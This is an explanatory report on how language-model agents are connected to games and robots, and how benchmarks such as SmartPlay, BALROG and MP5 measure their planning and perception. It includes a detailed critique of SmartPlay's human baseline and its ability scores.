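# Language-model agents in games and robotics: benchmarks of planning and active perception

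## How a language model is connected to a game or a robot

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to continue any text it receives. By itself, it does not see or move anything. Since about 2022, researchers have been connecting language models to game characters and robots. Software turns the situation in the game or the room into input for the model, and turns the model's output into movement. A model that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions in this way is called an *agent*. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, measure how well agents perceive, plan and act.

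Much of the early work took place in Minecraft, a video game in which the player explores a world of cubic blocks, digs them up and makes things from them. The game generates its worlds by program and, as *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out, has no score to maximise and no storyline to follow. Researchers therefore often choose a goal from the sequence of tools a player can make. The player chops a tree for logs, turns the logs into planks and sticks, and uses these to make a crafting table and then a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe breaks stone, which the player uses to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe breaks iron ore, which the furnace smelts into iron for a pickaxe that can dig out a diamond.

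### One turn of the loop

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) connects OpenAI's GPT-4 to Minecraft. Suppose the current task is to make a stone shovel. The software writes a prompt listing the character's inventory, equipment, health, hunger and position, the time of day, the nearby blocks and creatures, and the biome (the type of landscape, such as forest or desert). This information is the *observation*, which is what the agent receives at one step. GPT-4 reasons in writing about what the task needs, then writes a short program using ready-made commands. This program is the *action*. The software runs it, and the character moves around and crafts items, which changes the game world.

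Then the game sends back a message, for example that the shovel needs two more sticks. The message goes into the next prompt, GPT-4 rewrites the program to make sticks first, and the loop repeats. A separate GPT-4 call checks whether the character has completed the task, and after four failed rounds the software moves on to another task. Most benchmarks use simpler rules and end an attempt when the agent reaches the goal, the character dies or time runs out. One attempt, from starting state to ending, is called an *episode*.

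A robot can run on the same loop. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes RT-2, a Google model from July 2023. It receives a camera image and a question, such as which action would move a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift, and returns a string of numbers, seven of which set the gripper's position, its angle and how far it opens. The arm moves a few inches, the camera takes a new image, and the model receives that image with the same question. This may repeat dozens of times before the can reaches the photo. One turn of Voyager's loop, by contrast, can cover a whole task, so turn counts are not very comparable across systems.

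### What stands between the model and the world

The *harness* is the software that supplies a model's prompts, memory and tools and connects it to the game or robot. Any score therefore reflects both the model and its harness. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) divides an agent into perception, memory and reasoning parts, and *lmgame-Bench* (2025) lets the experimenter switch such parts on and off. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the perception part reads the game's internal data and gives the model a table with entries such as "Box at (2,3)", so the model doesn't have to find the box in a picture. The memory part adds recent positions and moves, along with written lessons from earlier failures.

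The *action space* is the set of actions the agent may choose from. *OpenHA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares action spaces for Minecraft at several levels. The lowest level consists of key presses and mouse movements. The next consists of motions such as "go forward", followed by commands that pair a verb with a point in the image (mine the log at pixel 100, 200). The highest consists of whole skills in plain words, such as "chop down trees". No level suited every task in the comparison.

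The higher-level a language model's commands are, the more work other software must do to carry them out. In Voyager, hand-written code does this work. On a robot, a separate *trained robot policy* often does it. This is a neural network trained on robot data to turn camera images or simple commands into movements. Google's PaLM-E, from March 2023, relied on such a policy. PaLM-E was a *vision-language model*, a language model that also takes images as input. According to Lee, it wrote commands in English, and a smaller model on the robot translated them into motion. For RT-2, Google dropped the smaller model and trained the large one to produce the motions itself, using more than 130,000 demonstrations that people had performed by remote control over 17 months. The result is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a trained robot policy that maps images and an instruction directly to robot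 motions.

In *OpenHA*'s notation, the large model in the two-part design picks a command *A* from the observation and the instruction, and the policy then picks a movement *a* from the observation and *A*. In a plain VLA, *A* and *a* are the same. The two-part design is faster because the large model runs only once per command, but the agent can do only what its policy can do. The policy in this notation also never receives the instruction, so any detail that the large model leaves out of *A* is lost.

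### Seeing only part of the world

A chess player sees the whole board, but a Minecraft player sees only the view in one direction and cannot see a diamond behind two blocks of stone. The diamond is still part of the *state*, which is everything about the world that affects what happens next. A problem is *partially observable* when observations reveal only part of the state. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives two causes. Sensors reach only part of the surroundings, so different states can give the same reading, and sensors are noisy, so the same state can give different readings. As a result, two places may look alike but require different actions.

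The usual mathematical treatment is the one in Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations and a reward. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of then observing o. Since the agent cannot know the state, it keeps a *belief* b, which assigns a probability to every state, and updates it after each action:

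b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum uses the old belief to calculate how likely each state is after the action. The factor O gives more weight to the states that fit what the agent has just observed, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

Their worked example has four squares in a row, with the goal, marked by a visible star, on the third. The other three squares look identical. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and an agent that moves into an end wall stays where it is. The agent starts on square 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, moves east and sees no star. To be on square 1 now, it must have slipped while on 1 or 2, which has probability (0.1 + 0.1)/3, about 0.07. Squares 2 and 4 each have probability 0.9/3 = 0.30. The remaining third is the probability of being on the goal, which is ruled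 out because the agent sees no star. Rescaling gives 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for squares 1, 2 and 4. After another move east without a star, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent is now probably against the east wall and should turn back, although its view has not changed. An agent without memory that always went east from a blank square would keep pushing against the wall until it slipped west.

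Perception is hard because a single view may not settle where the agent is, and the agent cannot correct its belief using a detail it overlooks. Planning is hard because the agent needs a rule for what to do in each situation it may turn out to be in, rather than a fixed list of steps. Kaelbling and colleagues add that every action both changes the world and yields information, so stopping to ask for directions takes time but may still be the best move. Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) states that the problem is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is fixed, which means no fast method is known, and that no algorithm can solve every case when the number of steps is unlimited.

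Language-model agents do not usually attempt the calculation. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025), which links language-model planning to this framework, describes only the available actions and the reward to its agent, both in ordinary language, so the agent has no table of T or O to calculate with. In most harnesses, the text in the prompt serves as the belief. It includes recent observations, notes, and the model's guesses about where things are. An important observation can be lost from this text, or a guess can be carried forward as if it were a fact.

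### The four choices behind every benchmark

A benchmark's designers must decide what the agent sees, what it may do, how long it has and what counts as success. Getting a diamond in Minecraft, which requires making a series of tools, shows how much these decisions matter. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) made this task a contest. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) trained a neural network on videos of people playing the game. Voyager works through the same series of tools by writing programs.

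| Set-up | What the agent sees | What it may do | Time allowed | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL Diamond, by Kanervisto and colleagues | A 64 × 64 pixel picture and the inventory | Button-like actions, 20 a second; crafting takes one action | 18,000 steps (15 minutes) | Points for each new item on the way to a diamond |
| VPT, by Baker and colleagues | The game screen | Mouse and keyboard, 20 actions a second, including dragging items in menus | Usually 72,000 steps (60 minutes) | Items gathered and crafted |
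| Voyager, by Wang and colleagues | A text description of the state | Programs built from ready-made commands | 160 rounds of prompting | First wooden, stone, iron and diamond tools |

An agent that sees the landscape only as an image has to recognise iron ore by its appearance. Voyager receives the ore's name as text, so its task is mostly planning and programming. Partly for this reason, *Voyager* does not compare its agent directly with agents that play from pixels. *MP5* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which describes a Minecraft agent that works from images, objects that accurate scene data is unrealistic for an agent in real surroundings. In one track of the MineRL contest, the organisers scrambled the inventory data and the actions into numbers without readable meaning, so that nobody could write rules by hand. This would also deprive a language model of its main advantage, which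 is what it has learned from text, such as what a furnace is for. One team entered GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, under those rules, using the trained network without any words as input.

The action space determines whether a benchmark tests motor control. With mouse and keyboard, a player already facing a tree needs 60 consecutive attack actions to get one log. Baker and colleagues put the chance of random play doing this at (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. Crafting also requires opening a menu and dragging items into slots. In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025), a valid "craft" command succeeds whenever the character holds the ingredients. *BAR* (2025) justifies a similar shortcut because current controllers cannot work the crafting menus reliably and its subject is planning. That is reasonable, as long as readers don't take the score as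 evidence of motor control. *RIG* (2025) instead allows only first-person images, mouse and keyboard, with no craft command.

Mouse-and-keyboard controls differ between papers. *RIG* rounds camera turns to steps of 5 degrees but allows up to 180 degrees in one action. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) offers eleven settings per axis with a maximum of 10 degrees, so a half turn takes at least 18 actions. The mouse in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has 1,800 settings.

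Time limits are easy to overlook, but they affect what a benchmark measures. Skilled human players typically need more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to make a diamond tool. In the MineRL contest, the agent only has to obtain the diamond, but the 15-minute limit still makes the contest partly a test of speed. Voyager's limit is on rounds of prompting, so a long walk uses no extra rounds, while a faulty program uses one up. Many simulators also pause while the agent chooses an action. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) tested search programs that took about 15 seconds to choose each action in an Atari game, for a twelfth of a second of play. A robot doesn't get this pause, because objects around it, such as a falling cup, keep moving while it chooses.

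The definition of success can reverse a ranking. MineRL awards points the first time an agent obtains each item in an episode, from 1 for a log to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond. An agent that always gets the iron pickaxe but never the diamond averages 547 points. Another that gets the diamond in one episode out of three, and scores nothing in the other two, averages about 524. The first agent ranks higher on points but lower on how often it gets the diamond (0% of episodes against 33%). Some goals have no simple check. For tasks such as "build a haunted house with zombie inside", Fan and colleagues used a model trained on Minecraft videos to score how well the agent's play matched the description.

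### Why games, and why language models

Games became tests of general agents largely because they have built-in goals and scoring. Bellemare and colleagues wanted tasks that were varied, interesting enough to represent practical problems, and made by independent designers, so that researchers could not tailor the test to their own methods. The Atari 2600, a console from 1977, had more than 500 games, all played with one joystick that allowed 18 inputs. Their software, the Arcade Learning Environment, detected the score and the end of the game automatically and could run games at up to 100 times normal speed. It became a standard test, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) lists the Deep Q-Network of 2015, which learned to play many of the games at a human level, among the test's successes.

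But the games on this platform ran the same way each time, which a program could exploit. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) note in *The NetHack Learning Environment* that the best method on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge memorised sequences of actions. They proposed NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 that generates over 50 levels anew for every episode, offers 93 actions and needs little computation because it draws its world in text symbols. The goal is to fetch an amulet and escape with it, but the score follows that goal only loosely, since experts can win while keeping their score low. Minecraft added a generated three-dimensional world and a far wider choice of tasks, but it needs more computation, and Küttler and colleagues had already listed a Minecraft platform among the computationally demanding ones.

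Players have also written a lot about Minecraft. Fan and colleagues collected more than 6,000 wiki pages, 340,000 Reddit posts and 730,000 videos with transcripts. An agent that learns only by trial and error has to discover every step from log to diamond, whereas a language model may have read the recipes. In 2022 the same group had GPT-3 write hints for some tasks, such as how to lead a pig through a portal into the Nether, the game's underworld. In February 2023, *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* used a language model to write the full route to a diamond as a list of commands. One early list used a stone pickaxe, which cannot mine diamond, and a later revision switched to iron. Voyager followed in May. In October, *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) put six games behind a common text interface to compare language models on the same test.

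## SmartPlay: six games scored for nine abilities

A low game score doesn't show why an agent did badly. An agent that dies early in a survival game may have misread the rules, planned poorly or walked in circles. Wu and colleagues built SmartPlay, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, to separate such causes. They chose six games with different demands, rated how strongly each game requires each of nine abilities, and combined the game results into one score per ability. The choice of games is sensible, and part of the interface is still in use, but the ability scores are much weaker, as simple arithmetic on the published tables shows.

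### The six games

Two of the games depend on probabilities. In Two-Armed Bandits, the agent has 50 pulls on two slot machines and must find out which pays better without wasting too many pulls on the other. In Rock Paper Scissors, the opponent picks its moves with fixed, hidden probabilities, and a win with rock may be worth more than a win with paper. The software shuffles the odds and payoffs between games, so a model gains nothing by always favouring the first option on the list.

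The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three rods and, in SmartPlay, three disks. The player moves the stack from the first rod to the last, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

Messenger takes place on a grid, where the agent must collect a message and carry it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. The task is difficult because the manual describes things in roundabout ways. In one example, the whale is described as "the main objective" and a restricted document as a robot. The agent sees an airplane, a fish and a robot, and must work out that it should fetch the robot and take it to the fish. Level 2 requires more steps of reasoning than level 1, and level 3 adds distracting objects.

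Crafter, which Danijar Hafner published in 2021, is a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond, and the longest chain of prerequisites is seven deep. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) explains that the game generates a new map for each episode, that the agent sees only part of it, and that the agent's health, at most 9 units, depends on food, water and energy. The episode ends when health runs out, so the agent has to keep itself fed and fight off zombies while it works towards better tools.

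In the Minecraft task, the agent must find a particular biome, such as a forest. It can only walk and may not craft anything.

| Game | Actions | Step limit | Past steps in the prompt | Trials | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 2 | 50 | 50 | 20 | Pulls on the better machine |
| Rock Paper Scissors | 3 | 50 | 50 | 20 | Rounds in which the agent made the best choice |
| Hanoi | 6 | 30 | 30 | 10 | Disks on the last rod |
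| Messenger | 5 | 4 to 128 | 2 | 100 | Reward, with −1 for a loss |
| Crafter | 17 | 10,000 | 5 | 10 | Achievements unlocked so far, added up over every step |
| Minecraft | 4 | 200 | 2 | 20 | 1 for finding the biome, otherwise 0 |

### How a scene becomes a prompt

All six games share one programming interface. After each action, the code that Wu and colleagues released returns the game's manual, a text observation, a record of recent steps and the score. The manual for Bandits is two sentences long. The one for Crafter is more than a page long and comes from the source text of Hafner's paper, by way of SPRING, an earlier project of Wu's. It lists all 22 achievements with their prerequisites, so the agent doesn't have to discover that iron requires a stone pickaxe, but it leaves out quantities. According to Wu and colleagues, a crafting table takes two pieces of wood and a furnace takes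 eight stones, and the agent has to learn this by failing.

The software then prompts the model twice per move. The first prompt contains the manual, the recent history and the current observation, and asks the model to think step by step and give the next action. The second asks it to pick one action from the list and write it out exactly, so that the software can match the answer to a move. The model has no tools or notes, and its only memory is the recent history in the prompt, which covers the number of past steps given in the table above.

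Most language models in 2023 could not take images, so Wu and colleagues converted the Minecraft scene into text. The task runs on MineDojo, a platform by Fan and colleagues, which supplies the type of every block hit by simulated laser rays and a three-dimensional grid of the blocks around the character. The software groups touching blocks of the same type, then lists each group's type, the distance and direction of its nearest block, and the share of the screen the group covers. In one scene, grass is 3.87 blocks away and covers 38% of the screen, water is 33.88 blocks away and covers 1%, and wood is 24.50 blocks away and covers 0%.

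The game's own data supplies the labels, as in Voyager, so the model is told about that wood, which a person looking at the picture would probably miss. The task therefore tests knowing that wood and leaves suggest a forest, deciding where to walk, and keeping track of where one has been, but it doesn't test seeing.

Wu and colleagues often saw models walk north for a while and then south, undoing their own exploration, and attributed this to a poor sense of space. But the prompt covers only the last two steps, which makes keeping track harder than it needs to be. It gives the character's current coordinates but not where the character was ten steps earlier. A person with the same two-step memory could easily wander in the same way, so the behavior reflects the harness at least as much as the models' spatial reasoning.

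### What the models of 2023 scored

Wu and colleagues reported *human-normalised scores*, which put the lowest possible result at 0 and the human baseline at 1:

normalised score = (raw score − minimum) ÷ (human score − minimum)

In Messenger level 2, GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, averaged 0.85 on a scale that starts at −1, and the human players averaged 1. That gives a score of 1.85 ÷ 2, or 0.93. The formula printed in the paper's appendix has human minus raw in the numerator, which would give the human baseline 0 and the worst possible player 1. The published scores all fit the calculation used here, so the error is in the printed formula and doesn't affect the results.

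| Game (human = 1.00) | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-0314 | text-davinci-003 | Claude | Bard | llama-2-13b | llama-13b | vicuna-13b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Rock Paper Scissors | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Hanoi | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Messenger 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
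| Messenger 2 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Crafter | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Minecraft | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

All of these models are long out of date, so the table is now of historical interest. In 2023, GPT-4 matched people at slot machines and came close in Messenger, but in Crafter it reached only about a quarter to a third of the human score. Other companies' models mostly scored well below GPT-4, and the three small open models scored lower still.

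More detailed interpretations of the results are less reliable. The checks below and the ability scores later in this section are this report's own calculations from Wu and colleagues' published tables.

Zero on this scale is the worst possible result, which is often far below what random play achieves. In Rock Paper Scissors, random choices would be right in a third of the 50 rounds, which is a normalised score of 0.39 against the human average of 43. The OpenAI model text-davinci-003, which predates GPT-4, scored 0.40, so it played no better than chance, although its score looks like 40% of human skill. It would score 0.01 if random play were the zero point. In Bandits, random pulls would score 0.56, and llama-2-13b scored 0.50.

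The human baseline also rests on little data. It comes from three people who knew the games and the interface very well, some of whom had helped write the paper. Each played Hanoi, Crafter and Minecraft once. All three found their Minecraft biome, so the human score is 1.00. But three players who each succeed only 61% of the time, the rate for GPT-4-0613, would all succeed in about 23% of such tests. The "40%" gap to humans that Wu and colleagues report for Minecraft could be much smaller, or absent for people new to the task.

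In the Minecraft row, llama-2-13b ties with GPT-4-0613, even though it lost most of its Messenger games. Wu and colleagues conclude that three-dimensional spatial reasoning was difficult for every model. With 20 yes-or-no trials, though, a success rate around 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.11, so the entire spread, from 0.43 to 0.61, could be due to chance. There is also no score for an agent that walks at random, so these figures may largely reflect how often a forest happens to be nearby. An average over 20 such trials has to be a multiple of 0.05, but the score listed for GPT-4-0314 is 0.592, so either the number of trials or the scoring must have differed from the description.

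GPT-4-0613's score of 0.26 on Crafter is its total of 700 divided by the human players' 2,680, not the share of achievements it unlocked. At every step, the software adds the number of achievements the agent has unlocked so far to its total, so an agent can raise its score by staying alive without unlocking anything new. An agent would match the human baseline by surviving 2,680 steps with one achievement or 122 steps with all 22.

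### Reciting the Hanoi solution and getting lost

Wu and colleagues' most interesting finding is that most language models could not solve the Tower of Hanoi when they had to play it move by move, although all of them could give the solution from the starting position. The famous recursive solution, which was surely in their training data, is to move all but the largest disk to the spare rod, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the others on top of it. For three disks this takes seven moves. Some models even wrote out the recurrence. The models that failed went wrong after a few moves, once the disks were spread over all three rods.

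Wu and colleagues suspect that positions from the middle of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle are rare in training text, where the question usually starts with the full stack. This is plausible because three disks have 27 legal positions, and the seven-move solution passes through only eight of them. After one wrong move, a memorised solution may no longer apply, and the agent needs to find a route from its current position.

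The disks also spread over three rods after the first two moves of the correct route, so a model could instead know the right list of moves but fail to work out how far along it is. Starting the puzzle from each of the 27 positions would help to tell the two explanations apart, but Wu and colleagues tested only the standard start. They take the finding as a sign that games resist contamination, meaning the inflation of scores by test material in the training data. That seems partly right, since having read the answer was clearly not enough to solve the puzzle.

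Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in NetHack, a dungeon game in the later suite *BALROG*. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly described such food as very dangerous when they asked it separately.

The Hanoi score makes the result harder to interpret because it counts the disks on the last rod, which is a poor measure of progress. A player who puts the two smaller disks on the last rod and leaves the largest on the first gets two thirds of the points, but still needs seven moves, as many as at the start, because the small disks must be moved out of the way again. A player who is three moves into the correct solution, with four to go, scores zero.

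GPT-4-0613's average of 2.5 disks over ten games therefore does not show how often it solved the puzzle. If the score counts disks in place when the game ends, it solved between five and eight of the ten games. Claude and Bard averaged 2 disks and may never have solved it. Wu and colleagues define a completion rate for this game, but their results table includes only the disk count.

### Nine scores from six games

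For the ability scores, Wu and colleagues gave each game a degree on each ability, from 1 up to 3 or 4.

| Ability | From lowest to highest degree | Bandits | Rock Paper Scissors | Hanoi | Messenger 2 | Crafter | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text understanding | A few fixed lines to over a page | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Reasoning | At most one step of deduction to more than three | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
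| Instruction following | One rule to five or more | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Planning | Under five steps to several goals at once | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Generalisation | Fixed setting to newly generated worlds | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding the odds | No randomness to randomness at the core | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Learning from interactions | Nothing to learn to five or more lessons | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
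| Error handling | Not required to rethinking the plan | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Spatial reasoning | None to three dimensions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

An ability score is the average of the normalised game scores, weighted by these degrees:

ability score = Σ (degree × game score) ÷ Σ degree

For GPT-4-0613 and planning, with Messenger at level 2, the weighted sum of the game scores is 1 × 1.00 + 1 × 0.91 + 3 × 0.83 + 2 × 0.93 + 3 × 0.26 + 1 × 0.61 = 7.65. Dividing by the sum of the degrees, 11, gives a planning score of 0.70. For spatial reasoning, the same game scores with different degrees give 6.95 ÷ 10, also 0.70.

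The rows for reasoning and planning are identical, so every agent gets the same score for both, and a difference between two agents on these abilities is a single finding. Wu and colleagues nevertheless mention both when comparing models. For example, they describe GPT-4-0613 as slightly worse than the March version at planning and reasoning, and Claude as better than Bard at both.

SmartPlay's six game scores are more informative than its nine ability scores, which are weighted averages of the game scores and so contain at most six independent pieces of information. The weights are also similar across abilities, so the ability scores vary little. GPT-4-0613's game scores range from 0.26 to 1.00, while its ability scores range from 0.65 (error handling) to 0.78 (understanding the odds).

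The scale makes this worse because it starts at 1 rather than 0, so a game that needs no spatial reasoning still counts towards the spatial reasoning score. Bandits, Rock Paper Scissors and Hanoi make up three tenths of that score's weight, so an agent that played them perfectly and scored 0 on every game with a map would still get 0.30. Leaving out these three games lowers GPT-4-0613's score from 0.70 to 0.60. Leaving out the three games in which error handling is "not required" lowers its error-handling score from 0.65 to 0.52.

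Better weights could fix all of these problems. A harder one is that a poor result in a game lowers the score for every ability the game involves. Wu and colleagues list learning from interactions among GPT-4's weaker points, and the formula gives GPT-4-0613 only 0.68 for it. But the model scored 1.00 in Bandits and 0.91 in Rock Paper Scissors, where learning from past rounds is most of the task, and the paper describes proprietary models such as GPT-4 exploring first and then exploiting what they found. The low figure comes from Crafter, which has a third of the weight; without it, the figure would be 0.89. An agent may do badly in Crafter because it starves, gets lost or meets a skeleton, and any of these would also lower its score for learning.

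The degrees are the designers' judgement, and other designers judge differently. Wu and colleagues give Crafter the top degree for planning, but Paglieri and colleagues, in a similar table of skills for their own suite, mark it as not testing long-term planning. Within SmartPlay, the text puts planning first among the challenges of the Minecraft task, but the table gives it the lowest degree.

Level 2 of Messenger is supposed to be harder than level 1, but both versions of GPT-4 scored higher on it, and Claude's score rose from 0.44 to 0.60.

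A claim about a particular ability is better supported when a test changes one demand and keeps everything else the same. *FromPitch2Board* (Zang, 2026) does this with a football-management simulation. GPT-5.6 earned 46.1 league points per season when it only chose the team and tactics, 58.1 when it could also buy players, and 46.8 when it had to handle sales and budgets as well. In that last step, the share of decisions it skipped rose from 1.1% to 57.9%. The world, the opponents and the scoring stayed the same, so the added duties are the likely cause of the drop. The paper also compares agents with a simple rule-following program that played 100 seasons in each setting, which is a far more stable baseline than three experts playing one game each.

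The evidence no longer supports the idea that SmartPlay separates its nine abilities, but *Observer, Not Player* (2025) still describes the suite as isolating them.

### Crafter after SmartPlay

Nobody seems to have published SmartPlay results for recent models. Papers since mid-2025 cite the benchmark without running it, and as of December 2024 Wu and colleagues had not updated the public code since April of that year. Crafter is the part of SmartPlay still in use. Paglieri and colleagues reused SmartPlay's text descriptions of the game for BALROG, which also includes NetHack and four other games. They wanted harder tests because they thought some earlier game suites, whose most difficult games were ones like Crafter, were close to saturation.

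BALROG scores an agent by the share of the 22 achievements it unlocks in an episode, which is much easier to interpret than SmartPlay's running total. GPT-4o led the first text-only results with 33.1%, or about seven achievements. The two benchmarks measure different things, so this figure can't be compared with GPT-4's 0.26 on SmartPlay. Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, which republishes the leaderboard, also uses the percentage of achievements.

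Later models score roughly twice as high as the early small ones and well above GPT-4o. *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboard scores of 57.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, 55.0% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro Thinking and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 49.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. The order of these four is uncertain because each model played ten episodes and the standard errors are three to six points. The best model unlocks between 12 and 13 of the 22 achievements on average, using a plain harness with a short history.

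A better harness can raise scores as much as a much stronger model can. *AutoMem* started from Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open model, which scored 19.6% with the last 16 steps in its prompt and 25.0% when it could also keep notes in files. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read complete records of Qwen's games and rewrote the prompts, the code and the layout of the notes. These revisions raised Qwen's score to 47.3% without changing its weights. Training a separate copy of the model to manage the notes added another four points. The method kept a revision only if it raised the average score on a fixed set of worlds, which favours changes that happen to suit those worlds. Still, Qwen2.5-72B, more than twice the size, scored 27.3% with the standard harness.

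How a game is described to the model also affects its score. SmartPlay and BALROG describe Crafter in phrases such as "water 5 steps to your south-west". *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) replaced these with a small map in which each square is a symbol, such as a tree or a wavy line for water, and a legend explains the symbols. All five models tested did better on Crafter with the map. Some of the difficulty that SmartPlay attributed to the models' spatial reasoning may therefore have come from its sentences, which require the model to reconstruct the layout at every step.

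The same group ran a bigger experiment on Craftax, an extended version of Crafter with nine floors. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, played five episodes in each of three formats. It earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with the symbol map, 3.7% with images, and 0.3% with Craftax's original text, a list of all 99 visible squares by coordinates. The layout may not account for the whole difference, because the formats don't carry exactly the same information. For instance, the map comes with the player's absolute position, and the coordinate list includes the ground under a creature, which the map doesn't show.

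Scores from different Crafter papers also need to be compared carefully. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) also measures the share of 22 achievements, but stops the game after 2,000 actions and shows the agent its full history. *COOP²* (2026) uses a multi-agent version of the game with its own scoring, so its 809.0 for three GPT-5.4 agents playing together is not directly comparable to the 845.6 behind GPT-4-0314's entry in SmartPlay.

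Crafter and the games derived from it still leave agents room to improve. In the best run in the *GlyphBench* tests, a single Craftax episode, GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4% of the available reward after 2,304 steps. It had the symbol map, structured notes, written advice for each floor and the maximum amount of reasoning.

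## MP5: a Minecraft agent that questions what it sees

Unlike the models in SmartPlay's Minecraft task, MP5 has to recognise most of its surroundings from the screen image. Qin and colleagues released the agent in December 2023 and presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024. A language model generates questions for a vision-language model based on the current goal, such as which animals are in view or whether it is night. This questioning made the agent much better at recognising scenes. The evidence for MP5 as a complete player is weaker, because it succeeds in only 22% of games on the hardest crafting tasks and relies on ready-made code for much of what it does.

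Qin and colleagues separate two sources of difficulty. In a *process-dependent task*, such as making a stone sword, the agent must carry out steps in a required order. In a *context-dependent task*, such as finding a cow in the desert, it must notice particular facts about its surroundings. Their opening example combines the two. The agent must kill a pig with a stone sword, in the daytime, near water with grass next to it. It takes seven steps to get from the first log to the sword, and in the eighth it has to check for water, grass and daylight as well as the pig.

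### Five modules and two memories

The *Parser* splits a task into smaller goals, written in plain language. It draws on the *Knowledge Memory*, a database of wiki text, crafting recipes and players' tips from Reddit. The software turns each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the entry closest in meaning to the current goal. When no entry was close enough, Qin and colleagues added the missing knowledge by hand, so the database partly reflects what they saw the agent needed.

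The *Planner* turns one of these goals into a sequence of actions, using what the agent has learned about its surroundings, its position and its inventory. Its prompt also includes the two most similar plans from the *Performer Memory*, which stores action sequences that have worked before.

The *Performer* is ordinary code that carries out ten kinds of action, including find, move, mine, craft, fight and dig down. "Find" walks the character forward, jumps at obstacles and turns left or right if jumping doesn't help. It stops when the target comes into view.

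The *Percipient*, a vision-language model called MineLLM, answers questions about the current picture. It combines an image encoder trained on Minecraft videos with Vicuna-13B, a small open language model. Qin and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and trained a small network to connect it to Vicuna, along with a small set of extra weights inside Vicuna. They used 500,000 training examples, which they made with ChatGPT's help from about 50,000 screenshots and labels from the game's data. The screenshots cover all 60 biomes in the simulator and nine common creatures, including the pigs and cows that appear in the tests.

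The *Patroller* chooses the questions for the Percipient and checks whether actions have worked. If an action fails, the Patroller passes the reason to the Planner, which makes a new plan. The Parser, Planner and Patroller all run on GPT-4.

Besides the picture, MP5 receives the character's health, position, inventory and equipment, and the types of the blocks in a 3 × 3 × 3 cube around the character. It does not receive the biome or the weather, which human players can look up by pressing a key.

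### How the questioning works

One test task is to find a pig near grass in the forest during the daytime. Qin and colleagues print a dialogue for a similar search for a sheep on the plains, and the pig task would follow the same steps.

Before the Planner makes a plan, the Patroller asks which creatures are in the picture. If there are none, the plan is a single action, "find pig", and the character starts walking. The software submits the current view for checking at regular intervals. Suppose a pig has now appeared. The Patroller starts an empty list and asks again which creatures are in the picture. The answer, a pig, goes on the list, which becomes part of the prompt for the next question. The Patroller might then ask which blocks are visible and add grass to the list. It goes on to ask about the biome and the time of day. Once the list covers all four conditions, the Patroller reports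 success and the task ends.

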